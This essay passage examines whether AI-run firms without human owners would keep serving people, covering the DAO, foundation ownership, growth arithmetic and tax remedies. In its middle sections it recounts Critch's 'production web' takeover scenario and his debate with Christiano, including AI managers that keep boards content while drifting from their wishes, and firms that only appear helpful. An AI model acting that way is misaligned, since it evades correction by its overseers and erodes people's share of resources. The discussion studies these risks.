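People outside the fund rescued the money. The DAO's rules kept the attacker from moving the ether for several weeks. In that time, Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the software behind the whole blockchain, which moved the ether to where investors could reclaim it. Most of the people running Ethereum's computers adopted the new version in July. A minority thought nobody should be able to undo a transaction and carried on with the old records, which became a separate currency called Ethereum Classic.

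Other programs have done much better. Bitcoin has been processing payments since January 2009 without a company behind it. But in August 2010, somebody used a flaw in the software to create 184 billion bitcoins, when the limit was meant to be 21 million. Bitcoin might not have survived the year if volunteers hadn't written a correction within hours and persuaded others to install it.

Uniswap, an exchange for digital tokens, is a better example of software that can run without repairs. Nobody can alter the trading rules in the version released in 2020. Anyone can deposit a pair of tokens, a formula sets the price at which others can swap one for the other, and the depositors earn a fee on each trade. Having no suppliers to negotiate with, no staff and no stock to choose presumably makes it easier for the exchange to run this way.

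Maker, a lending system that issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, is harder to run and needs more supervision. When the price of ether collapsed in March 2020, some borrowers' collateral went to bidders who paid nothing, leaving the system several million dollars short. It covered the gap by selling new tokens. This diluted the stake of existing token holders, who could vote on interest rates and other settings, so they bore the losses as shareholders would.

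| Organisation | Who can still change it | Who gets the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsberg | The foundation's board, which a scientific academy appoints | Science and other causes, minority shareholders, and the brewery itself |
| A private American university | Its trustees | Students, research and the endowment |
| The DAO (2016) | Its token holders, too slowly, and in the end Ethereum's users | Its token holders |
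| Bitcoin | Anyone can write a change, but users have to adopt it | No one; fees and new coins go to those who process payments |
| Uniswap's 2020 version | Token holders, who can only redirect part of the fee | The people who deposit tokens |
| Maker in 2020 | Its token holders | Its token holders |

All of these except Uniswap's fixed rules had people who could step in when something went wrong. Tornado Cash also kept working without an operator after its developers gave up control of it, but it too did one unchanging job. So far, programs seem able to run without people if they never have to adapt, but a firm with competitors has to adapt.

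### How much carries over to AI-run firms

All these comparisons suffer from selection bias, because people write about the survivors. Marginal Revolution's *Why do universities have endowments?* (2011) notes that the typical American college has an endowment close to zero, so Harvard and Yale are poor evidence of what usually happens. Founders presumably also choose successful companies to place under foundation ownership. In an article for the Carlsberg Foundation, Thomsen very roughly estimated that the world has 4,300 independent foundation-owned companies, or 0.002 percent of all companies. Tax rules explain some of this rarity, particularly in the United States, where a 1969 law largely stopped private foundations from controlling businesses. But even *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023), a paper generally favourable to the model, calls it a bad idea to convert all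 businesses to foundation ownership.

More importantly, Carlsberg's foundation still has a board of people who can dismiss the brewery's directors, while an ownerless firm would have nobody with that power. The Danish evidence therefore gives good reason to think that firms can outlive their owners and compete without a residual claimant, but little indication of what happens when no person has control.

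Public authorities also oversee the board. The Danish foundation authority has to approve changes to a charter and can replace board members for gross violations, though it rarely does and can't step in merely because profits are poor. American courts can go further. In 2002, the trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company planned to sell it, and the people of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for their jobs. They could complain to the state's attorney general, who persuaded a judge to block the sale, and the trustees gave up the plan. Economists still argue about whether blocking the sale was wise.

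Similar caution applies to evidence that foundation-owned firms treat people well. Thomsen's review reports that they pay their employees well and dismiss them less often. According to Copenhagen Business School's *Research*, the firms also had better environmental and social ratings than comparable listed firms between 2003 and 2020. This may come from removing shareholders who wanted higher profits, or equally from having board members who live near the factory, care what their neighbours think and would be ashamed to see the founder's name in a scandal. If the second explanation is right, replacing the board with software would remove the cause of the good behaviour, whatever purpose the charter states.

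CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) groups Anthropic and OpenAI with Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. OpenAI's experience shows how a board can have the right to replace management but be unable to do so. In November 2023, the board of its controlling nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week of his dismissal. Trustees of an AI-run firm could face the same problem if the firm's suppliers, accounts and machines worked only with the system the trustees wanted to remove.

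Better records would help separate these explanations. Researchers could follow every industrial foundation from its start, including those that later went bankrupt, and note each time the board overruled or replaced the company's management. If companies whose boards almost never intervened performed as well as the rest and treated their workers and customers no worse, that would be some reason to think the people mattered less than the structure. It would not be conclusive, since managers may behave well because a board could intervene.

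A few foundations could run a more direct test by letting AI systems manage small subsidiaries while people kept their seats on the board. The boards would record every decision they reversed and estimate the damage it would have done. The most informative decisions would be those where profit conflicted with people's interests, such as whether to recall a faulty hearing aid that nobody had yet complained about. If the boards found nothing worth reversing over many years, including a recession or two, that would be much stronger evidence for doing without human boards than the history of Carlsberg.

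## Whether competition favours firms that pay nothing to people

A human board can overrule an AI manager, but it may stop doing so if rivals that never consult anyone are taking its customers. Dividends could come under the same pressure. If two firms earn the same return, one that reinvests everything grows faster than one that pays part of it to people. Firms that paid people nothing would eventually own almost the whole economy. At ordinary rates of return, though, they would need more than a century to own even half of it, and several features of real economies could slow or stop this.

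### The production web

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch told the best-known story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Soon the software manages staff directly and settles their disputes. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, start trading with one another faster than people can follow, forming a network that Critch calls a "production web". Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all of their workers.

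At each step, the people who deal with these companies have little reason to object. The workers leave with generous retirement packages, and customers get cheap goods. Regulators can't easily prove harm, because harm under competition law depends mainly on whether consumers are worse off. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and auditors lose the records they relied on. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, everyone depends on the factories. The companies no longer need to please anybody, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

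Critch varied the details of his scenario to show that the order of events makes little difference as long as competition keeps rewarding faster production. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules, those countries boom, and stricter countries then relax their rules too. He compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon rejoins them, so it can be easier to change the whole group's plans than to keep one person away. Critch likewise doubted that fixing one company's AI would be enough, and he also wanted to reduce the competitive pressure on all companies.

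### Why would shareholders lose?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the story doesn't explain what happens to the shareholders. Its companies roughly maximise production, and he asked why any company would do that if its AI managers wanted what its shareholders wanted. A loyal firm could automate just as fully, trade in the same network and invest just as well, then hand over the proceeds whenever its shareholders asked. Competition explains why firms produce and save a great deal, but it doesn't determine who eventually gets the wealth.

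He raised the same problem about the ending. If water were running out, a manager loyal to people would work as hard to secure it as other managers worked to secure steel. It would also warn its board long before then.

Critch replied that the managers might start out loyal and become less so. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. It warns that its decisions will suit the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they can't reach an agreement. Critch also objected to treating loyalty as something an AI system either has or lacks. He argued that a system can be very close to perfect and still not be safe, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

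Christiano didn't accept that such a chief executive was only slightly disloyal. If it keeps the board happy while moving further from what the board wants, it has failed in exactly the way that alignment research tries to prevent. He thought the story was dangerous only to the extent that its AI systems were badly aligned.

### Competing cultures

Critch then described two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A group emerges in A that cares only about efficiency and power. Its automated companies make A more productive, so B feels threatened and lets a similar group develop. Each change is too small to make the leaders of A and B negotiate, and by the time they want to, they have lost control. The AI systems in this story do what their owners want, but the owners have stopped caring about human survival.

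Christiano asked why the power-seekers would win, since people who care about human welfare can also invest for the future and would need only a small part of their wealth to give everyone a rapidly rising standard of living. Critch answered that the easiest way for B to gain influence might be to invest in the power-seekers' companies or copy them. There would then be more such companies, and they could cooperate easily because they would all have simple goals. He drew on a suggestion by Wei Dai, another writer on AI, that groups with uniform values coordinate better than groups with mixed ones.

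Christiano asked for a concrete case and suggested the American and Chinese widget industries. He argued that an American firm that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would eliminate the generous firm. A firm loyal to Americans would also sell its methods, so he saw no reason why the two industries should cooperate better than the two countries. Critch replied that highly automated companies would be skilled negotiators, and that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. He argued that the parts of a company best at such deals would be those selected for speed and simplicity, and that they would gradually take over the company.

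By the end of the exchange, the two men agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, and that better alignment and better cooperation would each help. They still disagreed about whether negotiations between firms and countries could fail disastrously even if everyone's AI was loyal, and Critch planned to sort out the confusions in a new post. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, thought people with loyal AI systems could ask them to work out how to cooperate. Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, argued that a few governments had the power to force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would tell those governments' leaders they were about to die along with everyone else. He thought competition was the main reason people might give badly aligned AI enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

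Critch put the chance of extinction through this kind of race between cultures at 10 percent or more this century, compared with about 3 percent for a single world takeover. *TASRA*, a later classification of AI risks by Critch and Russell (2023), also argues that large-scale harm needn't come from a single misaligned system.

Christiano seems right about firms whose owners can still get their money out. The monopolies' deal doesn't give disloyal firms an advantage, because loyal firms could make the same deal. Critch's account of the cancelled board meetings is more convincing, because it shows how owners could keep their shares but lose the ability to use them. Christiano's objection also depends on firms having shareholders. An ownerless firm has nobody to pay its proceeds to, so the question for such firms is how quickly they would outgrow the rest.

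### How long it would take

Call firms that pay people "payers" and ownerless firms that pay nothing "keepers". Suppose both earn 10 percent a year on their capital, and the payers give people 3 percent of their capital each year, which people spend. The payers grow at 7 percent and the keepers at 10 percent. If the keepers start with 1 percent of all capital, the payers have 99 times as much, and the keepers draw level after *t* years, when:

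- 99 × 1.07ᵗ = 1.10ᵗ
- t = ln 99 / ln (1.10 / 1.07), or about 166 years

The keepers' share of all capital stays small for most of that time. It is less than 4 percent after 50 years and about 14 percent after 100, but about 91 percent after 250. Their starting share makes little difference. If they began with a hundredth of 1 percent, they would need about 333 years, only twice as long.

AI could speed up the whole economy. If returns were 100 percent a year and the payers gave away 30 percent of their capital each year, the keepers would catch up in about 28 years. But a tenfold rise in returns wouldn't require people to spend ten times the share of the payers' capital. If the payout stayed at 3 percent, the payers would grow at 97 percent a year and the keepers would need about 304 years to catch up.

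| Return | Payout people spend | Payers' growth | Keepers' growth | Years until level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 7% | 10% | 166 |
| 100% | 30% | 70% | 100% | 28 |
| 100% | 3% | 97% | 100% | 304 |
| 10% | 0.6%, after people reinvest four fifths | 9.4% | 10% | 840 |
| 100% | 6%, after people reinvest four fifths | 94% | 100% | 151 |

In a similar calculation, Christiano estimated that if he saved 95 percent and everyone else saved 99 percent, his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If these are percentages of income and everyone earns the same return, his share would fall by only about 31 percent. But owners today spend much more than 5 percent of their income. Christiano mentioned a global saving rate of about 25 percent. If the payers reinvested only a quarter of a 10 percent return, the keepers would catch up with them in 65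 years.

People can also become much richer while their share shrinks. In the original example, the payers' capital has grown about 75,000-fold by the time the keepers catch up, so the payouts have too. Those payouts would buy plenty of anything factories can make in unlimited amounts. They would help less with land, because people's share of a scarce resource depends on their share of the spending, as it did when cars and robots competed for ore. A shrinking share therefore hurts people most when they and the firms want the same scarce things, which are also what people lose at the end of Critch's story.

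### Saving, returns and taxes

A payout slows the payers' growth only to the extent that people spend it. If people reinvest four fifths of the 3 percent, they spend only 0.6 percent of the capital, and the keepers need about 840 years to draw level. But people have to put the money into firms they can own. If they lend it to keepers, they earn interest, and the keepers retain any profit above that.

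The payers keep pace with the keepers as long as:

- payers' return − what people spend ≥ keepers' return

Firms that pay people 3 percent of their capital each year can keep pace with firms that retain all their earnings if the first group earns 13 percent a year on capital and the second earns 10 percent, both after taxes and waste.

Falling returns wouldn't necessarily protect firms that pay people from being overtaken by firms that keep all their profits. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) argues that AI moves income towards owners who save a lot, and that their saving gradually lowers the interest rate. But if returns fell from 10 to 4 percent for everyone, the firms that pay people would grow at 1 percent and the others at 4, so the others would still catch up in about 157 years. To slow this down, people would have to spend less. If they took 30 percent of the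 profits instead of a fixed 3 percent of the capital, the payout would drop to 1.2 percent of the capital, and catching up would take almost 400 years.

The result changes if returns fall only for the keepers. Suppose they all make batteries, and each tenth of the world's capital they acquire lowers battery prices enough to reduce their return by 1 percentage point. Once they hold three tenths, they earn 7 percent and grow at that rate. The payers, who work in other industries, still earn 10 percent and also grow at 7 percent, so the keepers stop gaining on them. The payers are protected only until the keepers learn to work in another industry, which would probably be easier for software than for a family of battery makers.

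Large fortunes sometimes earn higher returns than small ones. Trammell discusses the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the endowment. Piketty attributes this to big funds being able to hire better managers and choose from more investments. This advantage would at first help the payers, who start with 99 percent of the capital, but it would pass to the keepers if they ever held more capital than the payers.

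The most direct remedy is to tax every firm's capital each year, give the money to people, and let payers count the tax towards their usual 3 percent payout. With a 3 percent tax, payers and keepers would both grow at 7 percent a year, so the keepers' share of all capital would stay at 1 percent. With a 2 percent tax, the keepers would grow at 8 percent and take about 494 years to reach half of all capital. A citizen fund could distribute the money.

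Firms might move to countries that don't charge the tax, as they move to countries with looser rules in Critch's story. Christiano thought such moves would take effect even more slowly than differences in saving, and that war could transfer far more wealth than either. The arithmetic assumes that nobody takes the payers' factories, and I see no way to justify that assumption from growth rates alone.

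### The human ownership share

Sahil Sharma, in *Growth Without Us*, looks at the human ownership share, which is the fraction of all productive wealth whose profits belong, in the end, to people. He claims that when an economy grows as fast as it possibly can, this share shrinks at the rate at which people consume out of their wealth. The reasoning takes one line:

- growth of the human share = interest rate − rate of human consumption − growth rate of the economy

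People's wealth grows by the interest they earn minus what they consume, and their share grows only if their wealth grows faster than the economy. If the interest rate equals the growth rate, their share shrinks at the rate they consume their wealth. At 3 percent a year, it would halve in about 23 years and fall to a twentieth of its original size in a century.

The result depends on that equality, which holds in von Neumann's model, where firms reinvest all the surplus, but not in an economy where owners spend a good part of their income. If the interest rate is 7 percent and growth is 4 percent, people can consume 3 percent of their wealth every year and keep their share.

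Sharma's result looks much more alarming than the 166 years because it describes an economy in which the keepers already own nearly everything. At the start of the 166-year example, nearly all firms are payers, so the economy grows at only about 7.03 percent a year while capital earns 10 percent, and the payers' share falls by about 0.03 percent a year. As the keepers expand, the economy's growth rate approaches 10 percent and the yearly fall in the payers' share approaches 3 percent.

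*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar "dual" economy, in which people and AI systems accumulate capital side by side. It predicts that the human share will gradually vanish, and it assumes that the AI systems respect human property. When a firm owned by people reinvests everything, their stock rises in value, so reinvestment by itself reduces the human share only if the owners can never collect that value.

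### Which firms survive

Competition can favour firms that pay nothing to people even if no firm decides to stop paying them. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets select firms by results, whatever their managers intended. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes his claim that "Realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." In his extreme model, firms act at random, without foresight or motive, and an economist can still predict which kinds will survive. By the same reasoning, a coding error that stopped a firm's dividends could spread if it helped the firm grow.

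The economist Sidney Winter objected that a firm can't pass on a success it doesn't understand, and that selection is weak where competition is weak. The first problem is smaller for AI-run firms. A bakery that does well by luck may not know which habit to teach its next branch, but an AI-run firm can copy its whole manager, including the dividend error.

But selection doesn't always favour whoever saves most. Lawrence Blume, David Easley and Alvaro Sandroni studied markets in which investors can bet on every future event. According to Norman's summary of their results, correct beliefs eventually dominate the market if all the investors are equally patient and at least one has correct expectations. Equal patience matters because an investor who saves less can make up for it only by forecasting better.

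Suppose two firms divide their capital each year between a business that pays off when ore prices rise and one that pays off when they fall. The losing business returns nothing. Prices rise in six years out of ten. The careful firm puts 60 percent into the first business and 40 percent into the second, while the bold firm puts in 80 and 20. For each dollar it started the year with, the careful firm ends up with three quarters as much as the bold firm when prices rise and twice as much when they fall. Over ten typical years, it gains on the bold firm by a factor of 0.75⁶ × 2⁴, or about 2.85. It could give people 9 percent of its capital every year and still gain about 11 percent over the decade on a bold firm that gave them nothing.

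A payer could therefore beat a keeper by judging risks better. If both used the same AI model, they would make the same forecasts and the payer would lose this advantage, but having people check its work might restore it. A keeper that lost 4 percent of its capital a year to the unchecked, faulty work that Catalini and colleagues describe would grow at 6 percent, more slowly than a payer that avoided such losses.

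### Where the money comes from

Competition is most likely to favour firms that pay nothing to people when firms can grow only from their own profits. Blume and Easley's *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* examines the claim, often credited to Milton Friedman, that competition favours firms that maximise profit and so makes the economy efficient. According to their grant summary on Grantome, when firms have the same technology and can't raise outside money, only those that come closest to maximising profit survive. But the economy doesn't necessarily become efficient, partly because capital can't move between firms that rely on retained earnings.

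This can be a serious handicap for an ownerless firm. Suppose a keeper makes a product that everyone already has, and new factories would earn it only 4 percent. A payer in the same position can return the money to its owners, who invest it elsewhere at 10 percent. Even if the owners spend 3 percent of their capital a year, their wealth grows at 7 percent, while the keeper's grows at 4 percent. The keeper could buy firms in better industries, but its managers would have to recognise that their business had no future. In several studies, sales grew more slowly at Denmark's foundation-owned companies, which have no owners demanding dividends, than at other firms.

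On the other hand, paying out too much can make a firm fail. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, prove that an entrepreneur who maximises the expected total of dividends, counting later ones for less, is certain to fail eventually. Suppose, for example, that a firm keeps a reserve of $5 million and pays out everything above it. One year in five it loses $1 million, and every good year refills the reserve. The chance that any particular five years will all be bad is only 1 in 3,125, but such a run will come eventually and use up the reserve. A firm that let its reserve grow might never fail.

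A firm can fail without its owners failing, though. The owners may have collected dividends for centuries and put some of them into new firms. Counting only the firms that survive would make keepers look more successful than they are.

Dutta and Radner's entrepreneur offers dividends because investors won't supply capital otherwise. AI-run firms have the same reason to pay people only while they need people's savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models how an automated sector might stop relying on finance from workers. The sector compares the cost of becoming independent now with the total future cost of relying on workers' savings, minus what those savings will contribute. As wages shrink, workers save less, so independence becomes more attractive unless the cost of dealing with workers shrinks as fast. Once the sector no longer needs their savings,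 a firm would lose nothing by ending dividends.

### Rewarding the firms that pay

Firms that pay people could also gain an advantage if people help them recover from failures. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that either serve people, which slows their own growth, or use all their resources to multiply. Making humanity more prosperous isn't enough for the helpful systems to survive, because their selfish rivals benefit from that prosperity too. But systems that share software can all fail at once, and if people then restore the helpful ones first, helping people works as insurance.

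The same idea applies to firms. Suppose that once in 20 years, a fault in software shared by all firms destroys 80 percent of each keeper's capital but only 40 percent of each payer's, because people help payers recover. Over 19 ordinary years and one disaster, $100 in a keeper becomes about $122, and $100 in a payer becomes about $217. If the keepers learn to make the same repairs themselves, their $100 becomes about $367, and paying people is a disadvantage again.

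Lo and Zhao find that the reward works only if people can identify the helpful systems accurately enough and the systems still depend on people's help. Both conditions could fail. Identifying helpful systems takes effort, while everyone shares the benefit, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Severe penalties combined with poor checks can favour systems that only look helpful. For example, a firm could pay generous dividends in years when regulators were choosing which firms to rescue, then stop. Even when selection favours some helpfulness, there may be too little of it for people to survive.

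### What measurements would help

The payout rates of AI-run firms are unknown because the businesses in public trials have rarely made a profit. Once some do, researchers could record each firm's return, what it pays to people and how much of that money the recipients reinvest. They could follow every firm for at least ten years, including those that close. They would need to compare firms with similar technology in the same industry. Young firms often reinvest everything because they have good opportunities, so without this comparison it would look as if withholding dividends caused growth.

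If firms that pay nothing to people consistently grew about 3 percentage points faster than similar firms that do, governments would have decades to introduce a tax. A gap of 30 points would leave them much less time. If the firms that pay people grew just as fast because they chose better investments or raised money more easily, competition would be a weak argument against human ownership.

To test the dispute between Critch and Christiano, owners of a hundred AI-run firms could each demand an unplanned dividend of 5 percent of the firm's capital, on randomly chosen dates, and record how much arrived within a month and what reasons the managers gave for any delay. This would be a better test than comparing growth rates, because a firm can reinvest everything for 20 years and still serve its owners fully. Some of the demands should come when paying would make the firm lose an important contract,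 since that is when a manager has most reason to refuse. The owners should also try replacing a few of the managers. If nearly all the firms paid and accepted their new managers, Christiano's picture of loyal firms that save on people's behalf would be realistic. If the money was always committed to further investment, people would own the firms in name but be unable to draw on their wealth.

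## What could keep such firms serving people

People can lose out from AI-run firms because they own no shares, their shares never pay out, or they have too little money to be worth selling to. The main proposals for preventing this are to give people a claim on the profits, give them money to spend, tax the firms, bind each firm to a purpose, and build AI managers that obey the law.

### Shares for everyone

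Under Universal Basic Capital, every citizen would own shares in AI companies. Alternatively, a public fund could hold the shares and pay citizens from the returns. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) see both as preparation for a time when most people can't earn a living from work. The shares would act as insurance. If AI transforms the economy, they will probably pay more just as wages fall, and if it doesn't, people will still have their wages.

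A government could buy these firms' shares or collect them as a tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for equity taxes, which would make the public a part-owner of companies that develop generative AI.

The trouble with giving shares to individuals is that they can sell them. Suppose each citizen's shares pay $2,000 a year and an AI-run firm offers $40,000 for them. Someone with urgent debts may accept, and after enough such sales, the firms will own one another. Banning sales would prevent that, but it would also stop people from selling shares to pay for an operation.

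Even if a public fund refuses to sell its shares in a firm, the firm's managers may still be able to shrink the fund's stake. Suppose a firm is worth $1 million and has 100 shares, of which the fund holds 10. Each share is worth $10,000, but the managers issue 900 new ones to friendly firms at $100 each. The fund's stake falls from 10 percent of the firm to 1 percent, and its value falls from $100,000 to $10,900. A rule against dilution would give the fund enough free shares to restore its 10 percent stake.

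The managers have other ways to keep the money, though. They could sell the firm's batteries at cost to a sister company in which the fund has no shares, so that the profit appears there. Or they could make a profit and never pay a dividend. So the fund needs the power to inspect the accounts and dismiss the managers, as well as a protected stake.

The best-known precedent is the Alaska Permanent Fund. Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to save at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, and since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend. In 2025, the fund was worth more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident, and the dividend was $1,000.

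Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's Permanent Fund but doesn't guarantee the dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend from about $2,050 to about $1,020, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he had the authority to do so. The state now draws about 5 percent of the fund's value, roughly $4 billion, each year, while a $1,000 dividend for some 600,000 people costs only $600 million. Most of the rest pays for public services, so residents still benefit, but politicians can change who gets the income even when the fund itself remains intact for decades.

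If citizens have a right to part of a firm's profits, the firm isn't ownerless. But if their shares carry no votes, it has no owner in Hansmann's sense, because nobody has both the profits and the power to replace the managers. Such a firm would pay people only as long as its managers chose to or a court made them. If a government holds the shares and can cancel the dividend, the government is the owner, and the citizens' claim depends on how much they can influence the government through elections.

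### Money to spend

People can also influence firms as customers, if they have money. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester suggested that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. With equal incomes, for example, a woman with a dangerous infection would almost certainly outbid a man who wanted the last antibiotic to keep in his suitcase.

Equal incomes still wouldn't make prices a perfect measure of need. McAllester notes that needs also vary with people's health. Someone who spends half her basic income on dialysis has less left to bid for everything else, although she needs food and heating as much as anyone.

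The proposal assumes that firms respond when poor people get more money, and there is good evidence that they do. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied a charity's one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. Local businesses sold more, households that received nothing also became better off, and prices barely rose. But the sellers were mostly small, human-owned local businesses with spare capacity. Prices might rise much more if people and machines competed for something scarce.

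In the ore economy, people spend 200 and a machine buyer spends 100, so people get two thirds of the ore. If the machine buyer's spending grows by 10 percent a year while people's basic income stays the same, people's share will fall to 23 percent in 20 years. Their share would stay at two thirds only if their income grew as fast as total spending, including spending by firms.

A basic income wouldn't stop companies from selling addictive games either. Edelman and colleagues propose AI "market intermediaries" that would bargain on behalf of large groups of customers. An intermediary might pay the maker of an AI assistant based on how much its users' lives had improved by their own standards, rather than how many hours they spent with it. The company would then have a reason to help people stop using the product when it did them no good. But it would also have a reason to manipulate the measure,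 and it is much harder to check whether a life has improved than whether a subscription is active.

O'Neill and colleagues add that basic income could sustain demand for the goods AI produces. Firms as a group may not need that demand, since the steel company and the robot maker could buy everything from each other, so it is risky to rely on firms' self-interest to fund a basic income. The money has to come from shares or from taxes, such as the tax on AI use in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, whose revenue the government would pay out equally to everyone.

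### Taxes when wages disappear

Governments now depend heavily on taxing wages, and Korinek and Lockwood work out how quickly that source could dry up. Let *L* be the share of all income that goes to workers, and let *ε* measure how much less people work when taxes cut their pay. Then:

- the most that taxes on wages can raise, as a share of output = L / (1 + εL)

If workers receive 60 percent of income and ε is 0.5, the limit is about 46 percent of output. If their share falls to 10 percent, the limit falls to about 9.5 percent, and the government would have to tax wages at 95 percent to reach it.

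Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxes on consumption, which apply to people's spending whether the money comes from wages, shares or land. They estimate that a consumption tax of 37.5 percent could replace all current American taxes. They would likewise tax AI services when a person uses a chatbot for fun but not when a company uses one to design engines, because taxing the company would discourage production and eventually leave less for everyone.

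Recent proposals don't always make this distinction. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists several, including a 10 percent surcharge on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, and a 3 percent levy on revenue from the use of models. The defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey objected that such taxes would mostly make foreign models more attractive. *Position* (2026) defends a token tax and outlines a three-stage system of audits to enforce it. But a firm that ran its own model would have no token charges to tax, even if the audits were perfect.

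A bigger problem is that a consumption tax raises nothing from a closed machine economy. Most countries collect the tax as value-added tax (VAT), which firms charge on sales and reclaim on purchases. In the first period of the steel and robot example, each firm sells the other $24,495 of goods. With VAT at 20 percent, each collects $4,899 from the other and reclaims the $4,899 it paid, so the tax office gets nothing, however large the two firms grow.

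For this situation, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing the capital itself. They imagine an AI entity that owns all the capital in the economy and spends part of the output on goals of its own. People live entirely on the tax. A high rate gives them more now but slows the growth of the capital that will support them later, much as a forester who cuts too many trees this year has fewer to cut in the next. In the simplest version of the model, the best rate is:

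- tax rate = 1 − β

Here β is how much people value a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. If β is 0.96, the tax is 4 percent. The rate doesn't depend on the AI's productivity or goals.

That last result is sensitive to its assumptions. If people are less willing to put off consumption and capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax, the best rate rises to about 11 percent. On $100 of starting capital, the lower tax gives people $4.80 in the first year and the higher tax gives them about $12.70. After about 14 years, though, the lower tax gives them more each year, because it has left more capital to grow. The better rate depends on how willing people are to wait, and an AI firm can't decide that for them.

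American private foundations are a close precedent for requiring ownerless capital to pay out money. They must distribute about 5 percent of their investment assets each year, whether or not anyone has a right to the money. But a foundation can meet the requirement by giving to a donor-advised fund, an account from which donors recommend gifts to charities, and the money can sit in that fund for years. A tax on AI-run firms would similarly need to prevent one firm from meeting its obligation to pay people by moving the money to another firm's account.

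Corporate income tax falls on legal entities that aren't people, as Korinek and Lockwood point out, but it is an imperfect model for the new tax. It lets firms deduct interest and depreciation of their equipment, and together these deductions roughly exempt the ordinary return on investment, which the new tax would have to cover.

### A useful engine or a useless loop?

Edelman and colleagues suggest a higher tax rate for activity detached from people. To charge it, a tax office would have to distinguish an engine that ends up in somebody's car from a robot that only mines iron ore for more robots. It couldn't tell by inspecting the product, because the same engine could go into a family car or an ore truck.

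If the test were to follow sales until they reach a person, a loop of firms could pass by selling people very little. Suppose the steel company sells 10 percent of its steel to people as garden furniture and the rest to the robot maker, which sells all of its robots back to the steel company. An inspector could trace 10 percent of the steel's value to people immediately, another 9 percent after one trip round the loop, 8.1 percent after two, and so on, for a total of 100 percent. The total would be the same if people bought only 1 percent of the steel.

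The inspector could give later deliveries less weight. If each trip round the loop reduced a delivery's value by a tenth, the company that sold 10 percent of its steel to people would score 53 percent, and the one that sold 1 percent would score 9 percent. This is more sensible, but it would penalise useful projects that take a long time. A power station that takes ten years to build and sells first to factories might score lower than a factory making plastic toys.

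McAllester's shadow prices offer another approach. In the ore economy, the price of ore rose from 2 to 3 when the machine buyer entered the market, and a planner who counted only human purchases could tell from the difference that a non-human buyer was bidding. To calculate such prices, though, the tax office would have to know every firm's production methods, and firms would have good reason to misreport them if doing so lowered their taxes.

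Edelman and colleagues would use detailed records of what people value and why to identify useful transactions. These records might help with an addictive game, because users can say whether they regret the hours they spent on it. They are less helpful with an engine part, since most people have no opinion about engine parts.

It would probably be better to tax all capital, so that the tax office doesn't have to judge which firms are useful. The money could go to people, who would then buy what they wanted. The main drawback is that the tax would also discourage some useful investment.

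A tax on scarce resources would avoid even that drawback. Korinek and Lockwood explain that a tax on unimproved land, radio spectrum or existing mineral deposits doesn't reduce the supply, because the resource exists whether or not its owner profits from it. If an ownerless firm owned the mine in the ore economy, a tax of nearly 100 percent on the ore's value would restore almost all the purchasing power people had lost. But it is hard to decide which resources are really fixed. If explorers would find more ore at a high enough price, taxing away their whole reward would stop them from looking.

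### Who could sue

A firm's founders could require it to do something useful instead of taking money from it. They could do this with a purpose clause, a binding statement in the firm's founding document of what the firm is for. Suppose Maria, before leaving her translation company, had written that it must "help people understand one another." The program could satisfy that by translating almost anything, including advertisements for its own services. If she had instead required it to spend a tenth of its revenue on translating hospital leaflets for free, anyone with access to the accounts could check whether it did.

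But a precise clause can become outdated. Hospitals might stop using leaflets in 20 years, and a company with no members would have nobody to change the wording. If the program could change the clause, the clause wouldn't bind it, so Maria would need to give that power to a court or another outside body.

She would also need someone who could sue. If the program stopped translating the leaflets, a hospital probably couldn't take the company to court, because it had never paid for them and had no contract. The law deals with this problem differently for different kinds of organisation:

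| Organisation | Who can go to court to enforce its purpose |
|---|---|
| Delaware public benefit corporation | Shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less |
| American charity | Mainly the state's attorney general |
| Danish business foundation | The foundation authority supervises it and can replace board members for gross violations |
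| Cayman Islands purpose trust | An enforcer named under the trust |
| Company with no members | Probably nobody |

A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. This form wouldn't suit an ownerless firm, because only shareholders can enforce the balance, not the customers or neighbours who were supposed to benefit.
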